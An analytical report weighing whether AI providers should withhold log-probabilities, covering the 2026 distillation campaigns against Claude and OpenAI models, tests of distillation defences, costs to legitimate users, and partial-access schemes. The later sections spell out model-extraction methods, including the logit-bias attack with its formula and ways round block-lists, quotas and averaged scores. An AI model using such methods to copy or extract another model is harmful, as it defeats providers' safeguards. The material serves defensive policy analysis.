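Log-probabilities may help a real copier more than they helped the students in these experiments. In Nie and colleagues' mathematics test, training on text alone recovered 96% of the teacher's improvement, but the student and teacher had started as the same model. Copying a leading model is harder. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that training on a teacher's answers sometimes makes the student worse, for reasons that are difficult to predict. The wider the gap that text leaves between student and teacher, the more log-probabilities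 could help. They would also help more if the API offered prompt scoring, which some of the best training methods require.

Log-probabilities are also less useful to a copier when the two models divide text into different tokens, as competitors' models usually do. If the original model treats "whitepaper" as one token and the copy treats it as "white" and "paper", the copier must convert the original's probabilities to fit the copy's tokens. Log-probabilities also add less when the original model's reasoning is hidden, because the reasoning has already determined the answer by the time the copier sees it, and a probability of 0.99 beside that answer provides little extra information.

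### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
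| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies on politically sensitive subjects |

Anthropic had not offered log-probabilities through its public API as of 2025, and nothing in its account of the copying campaigns suggests that the companies obtained any. Withholding log-probabilities therefore did not prevent large-scale copying campaigns. MiniMax seems to have cared more about how capable the model was. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

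The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the companies gained. DeepSeek's total of about 150,000 is smaller than the 200,000 answers Chi and colleagues collected from GPT-5-Chat for one academic paper. Interconnects calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact", because a company still has to work out how to use the answers in training.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a different kind of campaign, which tried to extract the reasoning that the company's models hide from users. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot AI for a core part of the activity but published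 no evidence for this. The operators wanted text from models that return no log-probabilities when they reason.

The same month, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made broader accusations in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026). They accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They recommended three immediate steps, none of which is withholding log-probabilities: detecting suspicious activity, altering the answers sent to suspected copiers, and sharing intelligence between companies.

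### Whether copiers wanted log-probabilities

The strongest objection to this evidence is that the companies collected text because they couldn't get anything else. Claude's API didn't return log-probabilities, so a campaign against Claude can't show what having them would have added.

That is a fair point about Claude, but some of the other models that the agencies name did return log-probabilities.

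| Model | Companies accused of copying it | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | Up to 20 per token |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek (preview version), Moonshot AI | Available from the Gemini API until October 2025 |
| Grok 4 | DeepSeek | Probably eight per token, as for other xAI models in 2025 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Moonshot AI | All of them, because it is an open-weight model |
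| GPT-5 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | None |

Anyone copying GPT-4o could have collected log-probabilities along with the answers. We can't tell whether DeepSeek or Moonshot AI did so from the abilities the agencies list, such as legal work and writing. The lists may also be inexact. They include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, but the agencies say DeepSeek collected its data between late 2024 and mid-2025.

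OpenAI may be able to settle the question. Customers have to ask for log-probabilities when they send a request, so if OpenAI kept records of the suspicious requests to GPT-4o, it could publish the share in which customers asked for them. A share near zero would be good evidence that copiers didn't value log-probabilities. A high share would show that copiers wanted them, but not that having them improved the copies.

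Copiers might want log-probabilities for grading answers. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers against set criteria, which produced scores that could be used as rewards to train another model. Log-probabilities make such scores finer by breaking ties, but in Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests, GPT-4o agreed with people slightly more often when it compared two answers side by side and only its text output was used. A copier without log-probabilities could therefore get judgements at least as good, but would need more requests.

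Moonshot AI's later models also suggest that a copier does not need log-probabilities. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the company used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2, and a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. It apparently moved from a source that returned log-probabilities to one that probably did not. Raschka estimated that an updated version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best closed models in December 2026. It is unknown how much of that performance came from Claude, or how much better the model would have been with Claude's log-probabilities.

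### Tests of defences

If text is enough for copying, a provider could try to make its text less useful to copiers. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine ways of doing this:

1. A Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 of other kinds.
2. Jiang applied one defence to the answers. The defences were rewording at three strengths, replacing 5%, 15% or 30% of answers with plausible wrong ones, removing the working, and cutting answers off at 512 or 1,024 tokens.
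3. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters trained on the altered answers and then took three tests.

The student received no log-probabilities in any of the experiments, so even its scores without a defence show how well a copier can do when a provider withholds log-probabilities. Those scores were 67.8% on mathematics, 91.5% on programming and 8.20 out of 10 on conversation.

Most of the defences made little difference. With the strongest rewording, the student scored 69.4% on mathematics, slightly more than with no defence. Making 30% of the answers wrong lowered the conversation score to 7.63, but the student solved four more of the 164 programming problems. Only removing the working had a large effect, cutting the mathematics score to 31.4%, but it did not reduce the programming score.

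Jiang's measure may make the defences look weaker than they were. It divides the student's score with a defence by its score without one, and doesn't account for what the student could do before training. Suppose a student scored 65% before training and 67.8% after training without a defence. A defence that prevented all learning would keep the score at 65%, giving a ratio of 0.96, which looks like almost no protection.

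The fall in mathematics may also overstate how well removing the working protects a model. A student trained on bare answers might stop working through problems it could already solve. A real copier would probably notice the decline and leave those answers out, whereas Jiang's copier was deliberately simple and trained on every answer as it came.

Real copiers can also keep training the student after distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that some defences looked effective immediately after distillation but failed once the student was trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. They also improved students' reasoning using data that is easy to get from current APIs, and matched the gains from more sophisticated attacks that extract a model's full hidden reasoning.

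They conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if a copier can still reconstruct the reasoning, even approximately. Withholding log-probabilities leaves all of the text available, so it is unlikely to prevent this reconstruction on its own.

### Protecting reasoning and closing accounts

Anthropic and OpenAI have concentrated on protecting their models' exact reasoning, which both report is valuable to copiers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives Anthropic's results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects. A student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning solved 80.4%, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. The report doesn't include the student's score before training, so it isn't clear how much the student learned from either.

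*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the same pattern in coding and defensive security work. Student models given exact reasoning did better than those given summaries, even after a small amount of reinforcement learning. This seems to conflict with Javaheri and colleagues' results, but both could be right if longer reinforcement learning closes the gap, or if a copier can reconstruct more of the reasoning than the summaries contained.

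In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its new defences had cut the amount of data that copiers collected by about 90% to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure refers to reasoning tokens.

If a copier now gets a tenth as much reasoning for the same effort, collecting the original amount takes ten times the effort. Withholding log-probabilities would have an equally large effect only if access to them let a copier get the same result with a tenth of the text. None of the experiments by Nie, Jia, Wang and their colleagues shows a reduction that large.

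Anthropic's figure is also uncertain. The company calls its evidence early and can count only the extraction it detects. Some of the fall could come from copiers that it no longer recognises or that have moved to other providers. The figure also doesn't cover Claude's ordinary answers, which copiers can still train on.

许 reports that Anthropic limited access to Claude's reasoning, blocked attempts to extract it, and closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. The company says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away copiers' paid traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, a trillion tokens would cost $3 million. Needing 11% more text would probably not deter companies willing to pay that much.

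OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) also describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O'Shei reports that in an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra already returned no log-probabilities, so withholding them had not protected its reasoning.

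### Altered answers

Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that the agencies want providers to alter answers without telling the user. Jiang's results suggest that rewording answers or adding some wrong ones would do little to stop a student model from learning mathematics or programming. Changes aimed at a particular copier might work better, but Jiang didn't test any.

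Customers would also find mistakes harder to spot. A customer whose request is blocked can see that something went wrong and complain, but one who receives a subtly altered answer may rely on it. Anthropic says its system for blocking extraction wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests, which could still mean up to 1,000 in every million legitimate ones.

| Measure | What a copier can still collect | Legitimate customers affected |
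|---|---|---|
| Withholding log-probabilities | All the text | Everyone who uses log-probabilities |
| Protecting reasoning | Answers and any summaries of the reasoning | Those who need the exact reasoning or have to change their software |
| Closing suspicious accounts | Whatever it gets before the account is closed | Those whose accounts are wrongly closed |
| Altering answers | Text of lower quality | Those wrongly suspected, who may never find out |

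Protecting reasoning also has drawbacks for customers. Anthropic's new rules restrict editing earlier parts of a conversation when it contains Claude's recorded reasoning, and Anthropic acknowledges that there are legitimate reasons to make such edits. But this restriction protects material that copiers went to great lengths to obtain, and there is no comparable evidence that they sought log-probabilities.

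### Whether the protection is worth the loss

Even a small reduction in copying could be worthwhile if each copy did enough harm. Anthropic argues that companies have released copied models without safeguards strong enough for their abilities, and that people could use these models to cause serious harm in biology and cybersecurity. On this view, the harm from a copy goes beyond the original developer's lost sales.

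The average benefit of withholding log-probabilities is the harm a copy would do multiplied by how much withholding lowers the chance of one. Lowering that chance from 80% to 79% would prevent, on average, 1% of the harm a copy would do, and lowering it from 80% to 40% would prevent 40%. The campaigns against Claude suggest that the reduction is closer to the first example, because copiers put so much effort into a model that returned no log-probabilities. The reduction could still be larger for a copier who has only a little text, or for an API that offers prompt scoring or the full vocabulary.

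## What restriction costs legitimate users

Withholding log-probabilities may protect the provider, but it makes work harder for customers and researchers. They may have to send more queries, rebuild software, publish results that nobody can reproduce, or abandon some tasks or research questions about closed models.

### More queries

Suppose a company wants a model to label 10,000 documents and needs a probability for each label, with a standard error of 0.05. If the API doesn't return log-probabilities, the company has to estimate each probability by sampling. When the true probability is near 0.8, that takes 64 samples per document instead of one call.

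In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million cached input tokens (text the API has recently processed and can reuse), and $8 per million output tokens. GPT-4.1 returns log-probabilities, so the table shows what its users would pay if OpenAI withdrew them, assuming 2,000-token prompts and one-token labels.

| Method | Cost for 10,000 documents | Multiple |
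|---|---|---|
| One call, reading the log-probability | $40 | 1 |
| One call, with the model writing its probabilities in 30 extra tokens | $42 | 1.06 |
| One call that returns 64 answers | $45 | 1.13 |
| 64 calls, with a cached prompt after the first | $675 | 17 |
| 64 calls at full price | $2,565 | 64 |

The multiple depends mainly on how often the company pays for the prompt. If the provider returns 64 answers to one prompt and charges for the prompt once, sampling costs hardly more than reading a log-probability. Caching reduces the multiple less, partly because it can also make the single calls cheaper. If 1,500 of the 2,000 tokens are instructions shared by all the documents, single calls cost about $18 and 64 cached calls about $653, so the multiple is 37, compared with 17 if the single calls get no caching discount. OpenAI charges half price for batches of requests that can wait,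 but the discount applies to both methods, so the multiple stays at 64.

Many documents need fewer samples. At a true probability of 0.99, four samples give the same standard error. A company that only wants to know what share of its documents is spam can label each one once, because the sampling error in an average over 10,000 documents is at most half a percentage point.

The cheapest substitute is verbalised confidence, which *System1-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of classification tasks, uses for closed models.

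Sampling also takes time. At 500 requests a minute, 10,000 calls take 20 minutes and 640,000 take more than 21 hours. Some calls will also fail. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), which collected probabilities that models wrote out, about 1.2% of 345,500 requests to GPT-OSS-120B needed a retry, mostly because of rate limits and provider errors. At that rate, about 7,600 of the 640,000 calls would need a retry. The researchers also couldn't set the temperature for GPT-5.6 or Claude through the services they used. Samples from those models reflect the provider's chosen settings, so their frequencies may not match the log-probabilities an API would return.

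This budget doesn't apply to a model that always reasons, such as GPT-6 Astra, because estimating the overall probability of its answer would take many runs even with log-probabilities. At 300 output tokens per run, 64 runs on each of the 10,000 documents would cost about $22,400 at full price, but little of that is due to the missing log-probabilities.

### Rebuilt software

OpenAI recommended log-probabilities for setting confidence thresholds in classification and for checking whether retrieved documents contain enough information to answer a question. Developers who built similar features later lost them. One had used log-probabilities to score answers based on retrieved documents. After moving to GPT-5 mini, this developer started the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* and asked for another method.

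In another thread, *Evaluate confidence on GPT-5 response*, a developer had calculated GPT-4's confidence from perplexity. GPT-5 did better on the task but returned no log-probabilities. Someone suggested three substitutes, while warning that success was speculative: having another model look for hesitation in summaries of GPT-5's reasoning, running each request several times, or switching to GPT-5 Pro, which costs 12 times as much. The developer could also have stayed with GPT-4 and accepted worse answers.

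Some users can keep log-probabilities only by giving up another feature. *VERDI* (2026) describes a way to estimate a model judge's confidence from its written reasoning. GPT-5.4 mini returns log-probabilities only when reasoning is switched off, which leaves the method no reasoning to score. The developer who posted in *GPT-5.1/5.2* wanted a lightweight confidence signal for classification labels, but got none when replies had to follow a fixed data format.

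Google's changes broke systems that were already running. Users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* found that unchanged code had stopped working overnight. One had spent almost a year trying to use Gemini's log-probabilities for several projects. Access came and went, sometimes worked only through Vertex AI, and required different code after a software update. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer's classifier stopped working because it relied on the five most likely tokens. It ran on preview models, which developers should expect to change, but the changes also affected Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full release.

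One user in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* got access to log-probabilities by moving from the Gemini API to Vertex AI. The switch requires a Google Cloud project and a different way of logging in, which may be easy for a researcher but harder for a company with software already in use.

Validating a replacement score usually takes longer than changing the code. A company that deletes emails with a spam score above 0.9 can't assume the same threshold suits a score based on sampling or on the model's stated confidence. It has to test the new score on labelled emails and choose the threshold again.

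### Results that nobody can reproduce

*LLMbench* (April 2026) describes a tool for close reading of different models' answers side by side. Its author calls the display of token probabilities the "analytical heart of the tool", but the display works for only some models. The paper lists Gemini 2.0 and later among those that return usable log-probabilities. By August, J_Kvt could get none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the tool's users could no longer apply its main form of analysis to either model.

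The tool can save the prompt, the answers, the log-probabilities and the settings. Other people can then check an old analysis after the provider has changed the model or its API, but they can't repeat the measurement or try it on a new text.

Even text-only experiments can be hard to repeat exactly. Some providers let users set a seed, a number that makes software repeat the same random choices, but *Dutch Books for Language Models* couldn't set one for Claude. Saved log-probabilities would at least have recorded the other answers the model might have given.

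Restrictions also make new results harder to compare with old ones. The original scoring method for MMLU used token probabilities. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) instead had each model write the letter of its answer, because many recent APIs, including Anthropic's for Claude 3, returned no probabilities. They used the new method for open-weight models too, to test all the models the same way.

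Written answers are often a better test of a chat model, but their format can complicate scoring. Claude 3 replied in full sentences until Mai and Liang added an instruction to answer with a single letter. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* marks a closed model's answer wrong if it contains any text outside the required tags, even if the mathematics is right. Comparing the probabilities of the answer options avoids these problems.

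### Questions researchers can't study on closed models

Users can't always make up for restricted access by spending more. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reports that its authors know of no closed model since GPT-3 and AI21's Jurassic-1 that returns probabilities for tokens the user chooses. Without these, researchers can't directly compare the probabilities of two sentences that a model would rarely write, as many tests of grammar require.

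Standard evaluation software has the same limitation. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* explains that the likelihood versions of tests such as HellaSwag and TruthfulQA need an API that continues plain text and can return the log-probabilities of the prompt, so chat APIs aren't suitable. Restoring top-k log-probabilities for generated text would help developers compute confidence scores, but it wouldn't make these tests possible.

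Restricted access to probabilities has affected benchmark suites for years. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) dropped calibration from *HELM Lite*, a smaller version of their broad test suite, because many newer models didn't expose probabilities. They dropped perplexity partly for the same reason and partly because long documents are awkward to score. Both measurements were still possible for the suite's open-weight models, such as Llama 2, so restrictions on some models reduced what the suite reported about all of them.

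*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to predict when a model will click on the wrong part of a screen. It tried 27 methods on four open-weight models but only eight on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving out any that needed log-probabilities or other internal data. Access to log-probabilities alone would not have made all 19 omitted methods usable, because some also need the model's activations.

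The open-weight results were a poor guide to the closed models. For the eight methods tested on both, the open-weight and closed-model rankings had an average correlation of only 0.08. The average was 0.705 when the full set of 27 methods was ranked on different open-weight models and datasets. Chance affects a ranking of eight methods more than one of 27, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a developer would still need to test the methods on the closed model itself.

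Yu-Chung Hsiao's *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested up to 18 models as judges of other models' text, but the comparison with log-probability scoring covered only four, all from OpenAI. Hsiao says this limit was "by necessity, not by choice", because the newest Claude and Gemini models returned no log-probabilities.

### Who bears the cost

Nobody seems to have published a survey of how many people use log-probabilities, so the number affected is unknown. Forum posts show that some developers lost working features, but not how common this was. OpenAI and Google could find out by counting past requests for log-probabilities.

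Academics have the most questions they can no longer study, because they often need a particular model and can't switch to another. They also have limited budgets. At the GPT-4.1 prices above, $5,000 pays for the 10,000-document job 124 times with log-probabilities, seven times with 64 cached calls per document, and once with 64 calls at full price.

For small firms, rebuilding may cost more than the extra queries. Suppose building a new confidence score takes $5,000 of a developer's time. A firm that labels 10,000 documents a month would pay about $635 more a month to make 64 cached calls per document instead of one, so the extra queries would take nearly eight months to cost as much as the rebuilding.

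A customer processing 10 million documents a month would pay about $635,000 more each month. But a customer that large could afford to run an open-weight model on its own hardware or train a small classifier for the task. It may also be able to negotiate with the provider for log-probabilities, although no source here documents a customer getting them that way.

The laboratories that develop closed models face almost none of these restrictions in their own research, because they can compute the log-probability of any text under their own models, including versions they never release. Mai and Liang note that the evaluations in the papers on GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 used internal versions unavailable to outside researchers. A laboratory can therefore publish measurements of its model's calibration that outsiders cannot check.

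### The provider's side

Providers may have good reasons to drop a feature that few customers use. Supporting log-probabilities means keeping them working on each new model and with each combination of settings. When the feature became unreliable in early 2026, users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* had to find out for themselves which combinations still worked, and OpenAI would have had to fix the rest.

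Customers may also complain when nothing is broken, for instance because log-probabilities differ slightly between identical requests or because an answer with a high probability turns out to be wrong.

Some customers may need log-probabilities less than they used to. Hsiao's prompt warns the judge that it has been overconfident and tells it to argue for both "True" and "False" before giving its confidence. On subjective tasks, the judge's stated confidence was then more reliable than scores based on log-probabilities for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but less reliable for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

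That result is a weak argument for removing log-probabilities altogether. The judges answered different questions under the two methods, which may explain part of the difference, and judging text is only one use of log-probabilities. Arguing both sides would also add $16 to the $40 job on GPT-4.1, at 200 extra tokens per document.

A provider that decides log-probabilities aren't worth supporting can still reduce the disruption to users by announcing the change in advance. With notice, the Gemini users whose code failed overnight would still have had to replace their confidence scores, but they could have done it before their systems stopped working.

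## Partial and tiered access

A provider can give every customer fewer or less exact log-probabilities, or give full log-probabilities only to a few people it trusts. Limited numbers would mainly help customers such as the developer of a spam filter, who is unlikely to qualify for a researcher programme. Trusted access would mainly help auditors and academics, who often need prompt scoring.

### Shorter lists

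Most APIs that return log-probabilities already limit them to the top k. A list of five is enough for a two-label classifier, such as a spam filter that answers "Yes" or "No". If the next token is "Yes" with probability 0.36 and "No" with 0.54, only 0.10 is left for all other tokens, so both labels must be on the list. The spam score, 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.54) = 0.40, is then exact.

The same list is nearly useless for testing whether a model was trained on a novel. Even if the novel's author supplied the text one token at a time and looked for each next token on the list, an unusual name might rank in the thousands and so not appear. The Min-K% test depends most on such unlikely tokens.

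A short list also makes it harder to copy the model's full distribution. Nie and colleagues trained student models on lists of different lengths and used KL divergence to measure how far each student's distribution was from the teacher's. The divergence fell from 3.15 with one token per position to 0.69 with 100 tokens.

A short list does little to protect the last layer, however, if the API also accepts logit bias. Carlini and colleagues describe an attack on an API that returns only the top token's log-probability and lets users lower any token's score by exactly 1. Suppose "noon" has probability 0.665 and "dawn" has 0.090. Lowering the score for "dawn" by 1 leaves more probability for the other tokens, so "noon" rises to 0.705. If y is the log-probability of "noon" before the change and y′ is its log-probability afterwards, the original probability of "dawn" is

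p = (1 − exp(y − y′)) / (1 − 1/e)

which gives 0.09. The user has measured "dawn" without ever seeing it on the list. This takes about one request per token, compared with one request for every four tokens when the API lists five, and the results are less precise. Cutting the list from five tokens to one therefore makes extraction slower but doesn't prevent it.

### Restricting logit bias

Providers can instead let customers use both log-probabilities and logit bias, but not in the same request. OpenAI had already used this kind of rule in 2023, when it stopped users from combining log-probabilities with the setting that repeated their prompt. That change ended prompt scoring.

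Withholding log-probabilities makes recovering a model's last layer harder but not impossible. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, the best attack needed 0.25 requests per token with log-probabilities and 3.7 without them. Finlayson and colleagues point out that much of the work has to be done only once. After someone has mapped the space that contains all of a model's outputs, they need only as many scores as the model's width to work out each new full output vector. By Finlayson and colleagues' formula, this reduces the number of requests per vector without log-probabilities from 800,000 to about 33,000 for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo. Anyone could reuse the map if the person who made it published it.

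Removing logit bias altogether would work better. Finlayson and colleagues know of no way to recover full outputs without it. But they warn that removing it could make an API much less useful, because customers use logit bias to block unwanted words and control what a model writes.

Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a block-list, which lets users ban tokens but not adjust their scores. They say this would prevent their attack, but that seems to depend on how many tokens a user can ban. If the API removes banned tokens before it makes the top-20 list, a user could ban most of the tokens shown and see the next ones. With a limit of 300 banned tokens, as OpenAI had for logit bias, the user could see about 320 scores per prompt. That is too few to attack a model whose width is in the thousands, but with no limit the user could eventually see scores for the whole vocabulary.

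A provider could also limit the number of logit-bias requests for any one prompt. At five scores per request, a limit of 819 would stop a user from collecting the 4,096 scores needed to find a width of 4,096. The limit can't depend on the model's real width, or it would reveal that width. The provider would also have to pool all its users' requests to catch someone who splits the work between accounts, and Carlini and colleagues consider this pooling a significant privacy risk.

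Some defences change the model itself. Carlini and colleagues padded the last layer of GPT-2 Small so that its width appeared to be 1,024 instead of 768. Adding a second output layer with a non-linear step between the two would prevent the attack, but that layer would be very large. Finlayson and colleagues discuss existing model designs that don't have this weakness, but a provider would have to train a new model to use one.

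### Rounding, noise and quotas

No published work seems to propose rounding log-probabilities as a defence, so the figures here are calculated rather than measured in tests. Rounding to two decimal places changes each probability by at most about 0.5%. The spam filter would receive −1.02 for "Yes" and −0.62 for "No", and its score would still be 0.40.

Rounding would not hide much, though. The errors on individual tokens mostly cancel over a 1,000-token document, leaving an error of about 0.0001 in the average log-probability. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, training on a document a single time raised that average by 0.022, so a membership test would still work about as well as before. An author with access to prompt scoring could still test whether a model was trained on their work, but someone could also test whether a patient's records were in the training data. A user with access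 to logit bias could also undo much of the rounding by raising a token's score in tiny steps until the displayed value changes.

Carlini and colleagues tested adding random noise to the logits of GPT-2, ada and babbage. They kept the noise the same whenever a prompt was repeated. Otherwise a user could average it away, since averaging 100 responses would reduce it to a tenth. More noise makes the last layer harder to recover but the output less useful. With a typical error of 0.1 per token, a spam filter would still work well, but a linguist comparing the log-probabilities of two ten-token sentences would have a typical error of about 0.45 in the difference, which could reverse a close result.

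Storing the model's weights less precisely doesn't add enough noise to prevent the attack. The attack needed the same number of requests to find the width of LLaMA 7B whether each weight had 16, 8 or 4 bits.

Google's daily quota for log-probabilities was so low that the feature was useless to the developer in *Get logprobs at output token level*. A higher quota could suit most customers and still slow down extraction. Carlini and colleagues needed up to 40 million requests to find the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. With a quota of 10,000 requests a day, one account would need up to 11 years to send that many, but a company could still label 10,000 documents a day. However, someone with 24,000 accounts, the number Anthropic linked to the copying campaigns against Claude, could send all 40 million requests in about four hours.

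### Returning only the result

Some users need only a score for each of their labels, not a list of the most likely tokens. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) describes an interface in which the user names certain tokens and gets their probabilities at each position. The user then gets a score for every label, even those that aren't among the k most likely tokens. vLLM already supports this for up to 128 tokens.

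However, letting users name any tokens could make extraction easier than it was with logit bias. At 128 tokens per request, 33 requests would give more than 4,096 scores for one prompt. Repeating this for about 4,100 prompts would reveal the width of a model 4,096 wide in roughly 135,000 requests. A provider could prevent this by offering everyone the same fixed menu of, say, 200 tokens, including digits, letters, "Yes" and "No". An outsider could then get at most 200 different scores per prompt, even with many accounts. Nobody seems to have proposed a fixed menu, and it would exclude users with unusual labels unless they replaced those labels with letters.

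An API could also return the average log-probability of a supplied text, or its perplexity, without the values for individual tokens. Google has returned averages for generated text, but no one seems to have published a proposal to do this for supplied text as a defence.

Averaging log-probabilities over a text hides very little on its own, because a user can calculate the last token's log-probability by scoring the text with and without it. Suppose four tokens have an average log-probability of −2.0000, and adding "dawn" as a fifth changes the average to −2.0816. The totals are −8.000 and −10.408, so "dawn" has a log-probability of −2.408, or a probability of 0.09.

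Requiring at least 1,000 tokens and rounding the average to two decimal places would make this much harder. Each total would be uncertain by up to 5, enough to hide the contribution of a single token. To reduce the typical error to 0.1, a user would need to average about 1,700 pairs of requests with different padding before the part of interest. Researchers could still compare models by bits per byte and run a loss test on long documents, but they could not compare two short sentences or calculate the chance that a model would reproduce a 50-token passage.

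### Access for approved researchers

Prompt scoring and full-vocabulary probabilities are harder to offer to everyone, so several proposals would restrict them to approved users. These proposals build on structured access, which GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* presents as a compromise between publishing a model and keeping it private. Bucknall and Trager quote Shevlane's 2022 definition of structured access as "constructing, through technical and often bureaucratic means, a controlled interaction" between a system and its user. The controls are meant to prevent harmful use and to stop people from modifying or copying the system to get round the restrictions. Ordinary APIs already provide a basic form of structured access.

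Bucknall and Trager propose separate research APIs with more features, including logits, fine-tuning and continued access to older models. They reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. In 32 of the papers, the researchers or their organisation had built the model they studied. Another 22 used open-source models, and only six relied solely on an API. Seven interviewees, all mainly academics, said access strongly influenced which projects they chose.

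Under this proposal, each project would get only the access it needed. A researcher testing for contaminated benchmarks might get prompt scoring but not fine-tuning. A board independent of the company's research would weigh the benefits and risks of each application. Researchers might also have to sign confidentiality agreements or show that their computers were secure.

Most current programmes for researchers don't expand access to log-probabilities. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes available in September 2026, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic. Six gave credits, two gave seats (user accounts on a subscription), one gave computing time and one gave a mixture. Credits help cover the cost of sampling, but they don't give researchers log-probabilities that the API doesn't otherwise return.

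A secure enclave could let researchers use log-probabilities without seeing them. The enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs a program while hiding its data from the people involved. A researcher could submit a secret benchmark and the code for a contamination test, and the provider could supply the model. Only the p-value would come out, so the provider wouldn't see the benchmark's questions.

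Someone would still have to check the code, because a dishonest researcher could disguise other information as a p-value. Limiting the result to three digits would restrict how much could leak in each run. Bucknall and Trager describe a related idea from the organisation OpenMined, in which auditors write their code using a mock version of the system and then run it remotely on the real one. Charnock and colleagues think such tools could allow deeper access, but say the tools probably need to become more efficient and easier to run first. Current enclaves, for example, require everyone to be online at the same time.

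### Access levels for evaluators

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside experts who test models for dangerous abilities, with log-probabilities in the middle level. They also state which term in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice they think each level matches.

| Level | Access to the model | Matching term in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
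| AL1 | Text, including written reasoning and output from versions without safety training | "best practice" | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | AL1 plus log-probabilities, fine-tuning, sampling controls and safety-filter responses | "the state of the art" | Large increases in ability |
| AL3 | AL2 plus full access to logits, activations and gradients | "more innovative" | Step changes in ability, or when a release depends on the results |

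As Charnock and colleagues quote it, the Code calls for "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, quote a commitment to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". None of these phrases mentions log-probabilities. Charnock and colleagues match access levels to the Code's terms by their own interpretation, under which a company could provide the minimum access without returning log-probabilities. The commitment covers evaluators of the most advanced models, not customers or academics studying grammar.

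Charnock and colleagues say companies can clearly provide AL2 access, which includes logits, and that it is unlikely to pose significant security risks. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, use the same levels and also put logits in AL2. Charnock and colleagues cite access that OpenAI gave in 2023 as evidence that log-probabilities are part of the state of the art, but OpenAI has since released reasoning models that don't return them. Evaluators may still get log-probabilities privately, but the study could consider only public information.

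Log-probabilities could be especially useful when evaluators have little time, because with them evaluators need fewer samples. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Comparing the options

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open question how different levels of access affect the risk of model theft. The table therefore relies partly on the calculations above, and it gives the effects on extraction for a provider that doesn't also offer a less restricted interface.

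| Option | Uses it keeps | Extraction it hinders | Proposed or used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 list | Two-label classifiers, confidence in generated tokens, detecting model changes | Copying the full distribution, and recovering the last layer if there is no logit bias | Fireworks AI and Azure |
| Rounding to two decimals | Nearly all | Very little | No known proposal |
| Noise | Classifiers and averages over long texts | Recovering the last layer, if there is enough noise | Carlini and colleagues |
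| Daily quota | Small and medium-sized jobs | Anything that needs millions of requests from one account | Google |
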